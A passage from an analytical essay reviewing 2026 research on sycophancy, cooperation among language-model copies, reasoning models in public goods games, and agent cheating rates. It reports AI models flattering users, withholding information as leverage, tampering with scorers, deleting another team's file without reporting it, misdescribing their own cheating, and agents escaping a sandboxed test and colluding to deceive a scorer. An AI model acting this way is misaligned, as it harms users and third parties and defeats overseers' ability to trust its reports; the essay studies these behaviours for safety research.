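Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *FIGS*. They scored current models separately for sycophancy and for how well the models acknowledged the user's feelings and choices. A simulated user pressed each model over five messages, for example to blame a colleague without evidence. The researchers compared the models' usual behaviour with their behaviour under two sets of instructions. One told the model to put accuracy first, and the other also asked for proportionate warmth.

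| Model and type of failure | Usual behaviour | Accuracy first | Accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor acknowledgement | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra: poor acknowledgement | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

Asking for accuracy alone made the models colder, which suggests that warmth and accuracy are linked by default. But asking for both cut sycophancy by more than half in these two models without making them colder, and two other models showed much the same pattern. In this setting, sycophancy can change while warmth stays roughly the same. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the instructions that asked for both to match their own scoring rules, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. The accuracy-only instructions still gave the lowest sycophancy, so some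 of the trade-off remained.

People don't seem to need flattery to find a reply warm. Participants in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) rated critical replies the least warm, but their warmth ratings stopped rising once validation became sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) similarly distinguishes excitement, which people tend to like in a chatbot, from obsequiousness, which they don't. But it warns that the qualities that make an AI seem empathetic may also make it sycophantic.

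### Pleasing users and serving their interests

Users' preferences are a poor guide to what is good for them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

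The harm can also extend to people other than the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, sycophantic replies made participants less inclined to behave prosocially, yet participants trusted the sycophantic model more and rated its replies higher. Training on such ratings could produce a model that sounds more caring but serves people worse.

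This doesn't show that the warm models cared less about users. Ibrahim and colleagues asked each model the same questions with and without a false belief stated by the user. Some of the errors were on questions the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so lost knowledge doesn't explain them. A person who did this might be trying to be liked or to spare a sad friend's feelings. The two-weight formula doesn't distinguish these motives well, because it leaves open whether "other's reward" means the user's comfort now or their health later. If it means comfort, an agent with a high w_other could give terrible medical advice.

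Accuracy doesn't show concern either. The cold models were more accurate than the warm ones, but a medical textbook can be accurate without caring about anyone. None of these experiments tested whether a model would give up anything for the user's benefit, so they can't measure w_other or compare it with w_self.

One result gives slightly more direct evidence on whether warmth training made the models more concerned about users. Ibrahim and colleagues also had users say that the stakes were high or low. The accuracy gap between warm and original models averaged 7.42 points in these cases, practically the same as with no added context. If the training had increased concern for users, the gap should have narrowed when a mistake would matter more. But the average combines high and low stakes, so it could hide a difference between them.

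A better experiment would keep the user's mood and false belief the same and vary only how much harm the belief could do. A model concerned about the user's welfare should correct a dangerous mistake more firmly than a harmless one, even if the user would rather not hear it. A model that only avoids friction should respond to the user's mood and largely ignore the danger. The experiment should also test the original models, because safety training may already have taught them to be careful when the stakes are high.

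## Whether more capable language models cooperate more

If training language models to be more capable also gave them concern for others, more capable models should be more willing to help one another. This is hard to test, because a group of capable models may get more done simply because they are better at the work. In a social dilemma, a model may also decline to cooperate for sound strategic reasons. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, addressed both problems by using a setting where helping left the helper no worse off and by measuring willingness and skill separately.

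### Help that costs nothing

Ten copies of one model play employees of the same company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each copy starts with its own share. Each copy has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, a copy can request pieces, send pieces and submit any task for which it has all four pieces. A copy earns $10,000 for each task it finishes and then gets a new one.

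Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps the piece. The instructions tell every copy to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. The best policy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever anyone asks for and submit tasks as soon as they are ready. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks on average, which serves as the maximum.

In the two-weight formula, sending a piece is worth w_other × the recipient's gain, because the sender's own reward doesn't change. Any positive w_other is a reason to send. A model with a w_other of zero has no reason of its own to send or withhold, but it should still send if it follows its instructions. Sending therefore doesn't show whether a model cares a lot, cares a little, or is only following instructions. Withholding is more informative, since neither a caring model nor an obedient one should do it.

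### Separating willingness from skill

A group might do badly because its members don't answer requests or because they don't ask for what they need. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out which.

In the cooperation test, the system requests every piece a copy is missing, every round, from everyone listed as holding it, so if the work still stalls, the copies are probably not answering. In the competence test, the system answers every request truthfully, so any shortfall must come from poor requests or from failing to submit finished tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the maximum for all eight models, which date from 2025.

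| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (cooperation) | Replies automated (competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

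OpenAI's o3 came close to the maximum when the system did the sharing, but reached only 15.2% when sharing was up to the copies. Gemini-2.5-Flash showed the opposite pattern. Taken at face value, this is a double dissociation between cooperation and competence, but it comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show what happens when someone changes one of them. Gemini-2.5-Pro was good at both and GPT-4.1-mini was bad at both. Across all eight models, the correlation between the last two columns is about −0.17, so a model's skill at this job barely predicts how well it does when the job depends on sharing.

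### Was o3 refusing to help?

Each copy wrote private notes before acting. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found them in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none of the notes by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One copy of o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". GPT-5-mini also proposed swaps, although the game has no market. The researchers conclude that these models withheld information deliberately.

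The search was crude and counted, for example, every use of "leverage", even in a plan to leverage existing data. But a few false matches can't explain the gap between 39.3% and zero, and the quotations do sound like bargaining.

It is less clear that o3 knew it would lose nothing by helping. One copy wrote in its notes, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Senders always keep what they send, so this copy had apparently misunderstood the rules. The paper's sample prompt uses the word "transfer" for sending and doesn't state that the sender keeps the information, although a model could work this out from its own list. The prompt also lists every copy's earnings next to its name, like a ranking, which may suggest a competition. A model that thinks it will lose something by sending information, or that it is supposed to beat the others, might withhold it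 even with a fairly high w_other.

o3 was not completely uncooperative either. Without any automation, it answered 60.1% of requests.

### The odd case of o3-mini

o3-mini's result in the cooperation test is hard to square with the rest of its behaviour. Left to do everything itself, it answered 94.6% of requests and reached half of the maximum. When the system took over the asking, its score fell to 17.2%. Taking a job off a model's hands shouldn't make it do worse unless the automation makes the remaining work harder.

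Part of the fall came from unanswered requests, because o3-mini's response rate dropped to 76.5%. A task needs four pieces, so if each one arrives with a probability of 0.765, the chance of getting all four is

0.765⁴ ≈ 0.34,

compared with 0.80 at the original response rate. The copies also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which they had everything, down from 95.4%. Multiplying 34% by 60.7% gives about 21%, which is close to the actual score. The calculation is rough, since another holder may answer a request that the first one ignored, but it shows how quickly moderate lapses add up when every task depends on four replies.

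Failing to submit a finished task costs the copy $10,000 and helps nobody, so it is a failure of competence. The cooperation test therefore also measures some competence. In another example, GPT-5-mini answered more requests in the cooperation test than it did without automation (65.0%, against 45.4%) but completed only half as many tasks.

The volume of messages is the most likely cause of o3-mini's trouble. The system requests every missing piece from every holder in every round, and messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. A small model could easily lose track of that many. Its notes also don't suggest unwillingness. Only 0.1% of them contained language about withholding or leverage, even though the runs in which the researchers searched them went badly, averaging 27 tasks. Yadav and colleagues group o3-mini with o3 among the models that won't share, but it seems more likely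 that o3-mini couldn't keep up.

This weakens the case for separability but doesn't refute it. o3 also submitted fewer than half of its finished tasks in the cooperation test, so some of its low score was due to incompetence too. Its response rate of about 60% and the bargaining language in its notes are clearer evidence of unwillingness to cooperate.

### Does general capability predict cooperation?

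The paper's main finding is that capability does not predict cooperation. The researchers measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. These ratings had a correlation of 0.16 with the share of tasks completed.

With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. In a sample this small, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a study like this would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about one time in four. The result rules out a very strong correlation between capability and success in this game, but not a moderate positive or negative one.

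The measures of cooperation and capability are both imperfect. The share of tasks completed comes from runs without automation, so it mixes willingness with skill and isn't really a measure of cooperation. Chatbot Arena voters may reward a pleasant manner as well as ability. It is more striking that o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as the more capable o3, but a single pair of models can't establish a trend.

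### Which remedies worked

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. "Explicit instructions" told the copies to request what they needed, answer requests and submit tasks promptly. The bonus paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared. "Less information" hid from each copy the others' earnings, public system messages and its own earlier notes. The first row of columns below gives the number of tasks completed without any remedy.

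| Model | No remedy | Explicit instructions | Bonus for sharing | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |

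The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. This fits a model with a low w_other and a normal w_self, because the bonus gives even a selfish copy a reason to share. However, o3's response rate rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the share of finished tasks it submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%, although the bonus paid nothing for submitting them. Perhaps paying for every piece stopped o3 from haggling and left it more attention for the rest of the job.

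GPT-5-mini fits the researchers' account less well. The cooperation test classified it as unwilling, yet telling it exactly what to do helped more than paying it. That suggests it would have shared more if it had interpreted "cooperate" to include answering requests promptly. Vague instructions may limit cooperation in a model like this more than a lack of concern does.

Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse with less information, but its results varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

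### Reasoning models in public goods games

Many capable models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Two studies from 2025 found that these models contribute less than other models in public goods games, where players gain by free-riding on others' contributions. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado let models keep their points or put them into a shared pool. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while o1, an early reasoning model, contributed 20% of the time. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step also made it contribute less. This is better evidence about the effect of reasoning, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways, while the prompt leaves the model unchanged.

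*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game, in which seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every copy receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides the total equally. Each round, the copies also choose between two groups, and only one of the groups allows members to reward or punish each other. To punish another copy, a member spends one token, and the punished copy loses three. The prompt doesn't give the models a goal.

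| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free-riders (contributed 5 or less) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
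| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, and all of them contributed less than the other four. But among the three versions of o3-mini, which differ only in how much they reason, the one that reasoned most also contributed the most on average. Its contributions varied widely, so the increase may not be reliable, but the results don't show that more reasoning makes o3-mini contribute less.

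### Better strategy or less concern?

A model may contribute less because it cares less about the others or because it has worked out that free-riding pays. Suppose all seven copies are in the same group. A copy that contributes one token gets back 1.6 / 7 = 0.23, so it loses 0.77, while the other six gain 1.37 between them. Leaving aside the effect on later rounds, contributing is worthwhile only if

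w_other × 1.37 > w_self × 0.77,

which means that w_other must be at least 0.56 of w_self. Agent A from the first section, which values another player's reward half as much as its own, would contribute nothing. A free-rider in this game can therefore care about others a fair amount.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that contributes 15 tokens out of habit, without working out the cost, would look more caring than agent A. If it then worked out the cost, it would contribute less even though neither weight had changed, because its concern for others was weak all along.

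But these free-riders weren't very good strategists. If six copies contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free-rider ends the round with about 67 tokens, including the 20 available for rewards and punishments, compared with 52 each if all seven contribute. One punishment token from each of the other six would cut the free-rider's total to 49, so even a selfish copy should contribute if it expects to be punished. When most copies free-ride, they all lose. o1-mini earned less than any of the models without extended reasoning.

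One plausible explanation is that reasoning models match the game to a textbook problem and give the standard answer, that a rational player contributes nothing. That answer is correct for a game played once by selfish strangers, but a better strategist would notice that these games last 15 rounds and allow punishment.

Sharing information is free in Yadav and colleagues' game, so a selfish strategist has much less reason to withhold it. If strategic skill alone explained low contributions, reasoning models should share freely in this game. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which like o3 reasons before it answers, did so almost perfectly. o3 tried to trade information it could have given away, which made its group one of the least productive, so its behaviour wasn't good strategy. Since the two models behaved so differently, reasoning by itself is unlikely to destroy cooperation. How each developer trained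 its model probably matters more.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying only how long one model reasons. It would offer the model a series of trades in which it gives up points so that a recipient who can't respond gains more. These trades involve no strategy, so if the model requires a larger gain for the recipient per point it gives up after reasoning longer, it is giving the recipient less weight relative to itself. If longer reasoning changed the model's choices only in games where other players respond, strategy would be the better explanation. The experimenter should also tell the model what the points are for, because a model may treat anything called a game as something to win.

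### Memory and longer runs

Memory can help or harm cooperation without changing how much players care about each other. A selfish player has a reason to cooperate only if others will remember a betrayal, but players can also remember accidental failures to help. Suppose 5% of requests go unanswered by mistake, and a player refuses to help any partner who ignored one of its last m requests. The chance that a well-meaning partner has a clean record is 0.95ᵐ, which is 95% if the player remembers one request, 60% if it remembers ten and 36% if it remembers twenty. An unforgiving player with a long memory will therefore refuse to help most of its partners, even if they all mean well.

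The copies in Yadav and colleagues' study keep a record of past messages and actions, which gets longer in longer runs. All eight models answered a smaller share of requests in runs of 30 rounds than in runs of 10. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 88% to 72%, for example, and GPT-5-mini's from 100% to 54%. The copies may have been retaliating for past behavior, or the longer prompts may have made them more likely to overlook requests. The remedy that hid each copy's earlier notes also hid the earnings table, so either change might be responsible for o3-mini's 29% improvement.

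When the number of Gemini-2.5-Pro copies doubled to 20, the tasks they completed fell from 79% to 73% of the maximum for each group size. The paper reports a larger drop in efficiency, from 99.8% to 73.2%, but it compares two different measures. The 99.8% is the share of finished tasks that the copies submitted, while the 73.2% is the number of tasks completed divided by 400, roughly the maximum for 20 copies.

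### Cheating by current models

All of the models above are old. For newer ones, there is more evidence about cheating than about cooperation. Tests of cheating differ from tests of cooperation because they measure whether a model will break the rules to get a good result, which is usually bad for whoever gave it the task.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

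| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test has only 25 scenarios, and the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking of the models near the top is uncertain. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself. Neither point could explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

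The models that cheat least are among the most capable available, so there is no sign here that capability leads to cheating, though it doesn't necessarily prevent it either. Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating through training when they try.

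*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reaches a similar view. AISI asked models to find hidden strings of characters by hacking into simulated systems, within set rules. All five models tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of each model's training matter a great deal. But five models is an even smaller sample than eight, so this is weak evidence that capability and cheating are unrelated.

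Models also gave unreliable accounts of their own cheating. When AISI asked them about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and some described it as allowed by the rules. A low rate of detected cheating might mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better, and the second possibility becomes more worrying as models improve.

Instructions can reduce cheating, just as they improved sharing. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated successfully and four cheated more than before. Much of the improvement could come from models understanding the rules better. A selfish model would also respond to the threat of failure,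 so the drop is not evidence that the models cared about what the person setting the task wanted.

### When agents cooperate in cheating

Agents can also cooperate very well in ways that harm others. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from a security test's isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. This would count as a lot of sharing in Yadav and colleagues' game, but it plainly wasn't a sign of general concern for others. A test of cooperation should therefore also measure how the group treats outsiders.

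Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads in groups of agents, using 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated. When it showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated. Most agents that saw a cheat labelled "rejected" also copied it. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

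The jump from 33% to 94% is hard to explain if agents give fixed weights to their own and others' interests. Seeing a cheat may teach an agent how to do it or suggest that everyone considers it normal, but neither changes what the agent or anyone else stands to gain. The jump also means that most tests, which measure how often a model cheats when it works alone, may badly underestimate how often it cheats in a team.

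### What this means for Byrnes's prediction

Byrnes expects ruthlessness from AI that searches for its own ways to achieve goals, but not from models that mostly imitate people. GPT-6 Astra, which produced some of the mathematical results described earlier, is a possible test case. A later model in the same series, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

The low cheating rate counts against the simple view that ruthlessness and the ability to make discoveries develop together. It counts against Byrnes's view only if the discoveries came from search rather than imitation, which is still unclear.

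Success in mathematics is also no evidence of good character, because a model gains little by cheating when a computer checks every step of a proof. The same model might behave differently on a task where a false result could pass unnoticed. And the tracker tests released models, whereas research versions made some of the discoveries.

The high rates at the other end are no better as evidence for Byrnes's view. An agent that cheats in 62.8% of runs behaves badly, but taking shortcuts on a task is very different from not caring whether anyone lives or dies. If search were the main cause of cheating, the most capable models should be near the bottom of the table, but they are near the top.

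Serious incidents fit his prediction better. In July 2026, during a test in which AI agents had internet access and some safety filters were switched off, the agents took what AISI's *Incident Report* calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. These two developers had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test, yet their models were involved in one of the year's worst incidents. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded their task and used some form of deception. A list of failures can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong.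 But it does show that agents can have a low average rate of cheating and still occasionally do something much worse than take a shortcut.

On balance, the evidence from 2026 makes it less likely that current training methods automatically produce ruthlessness. Byrnes's claim about systems that learn for years with little human data remains untested. A more direct test would be to give one model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating increases reward and is unlikely to be detected, and measure at each stage whether the model still gives other agents free help. If it became more capable but stopped helping, Byrnes's prediction would be much more plausible.
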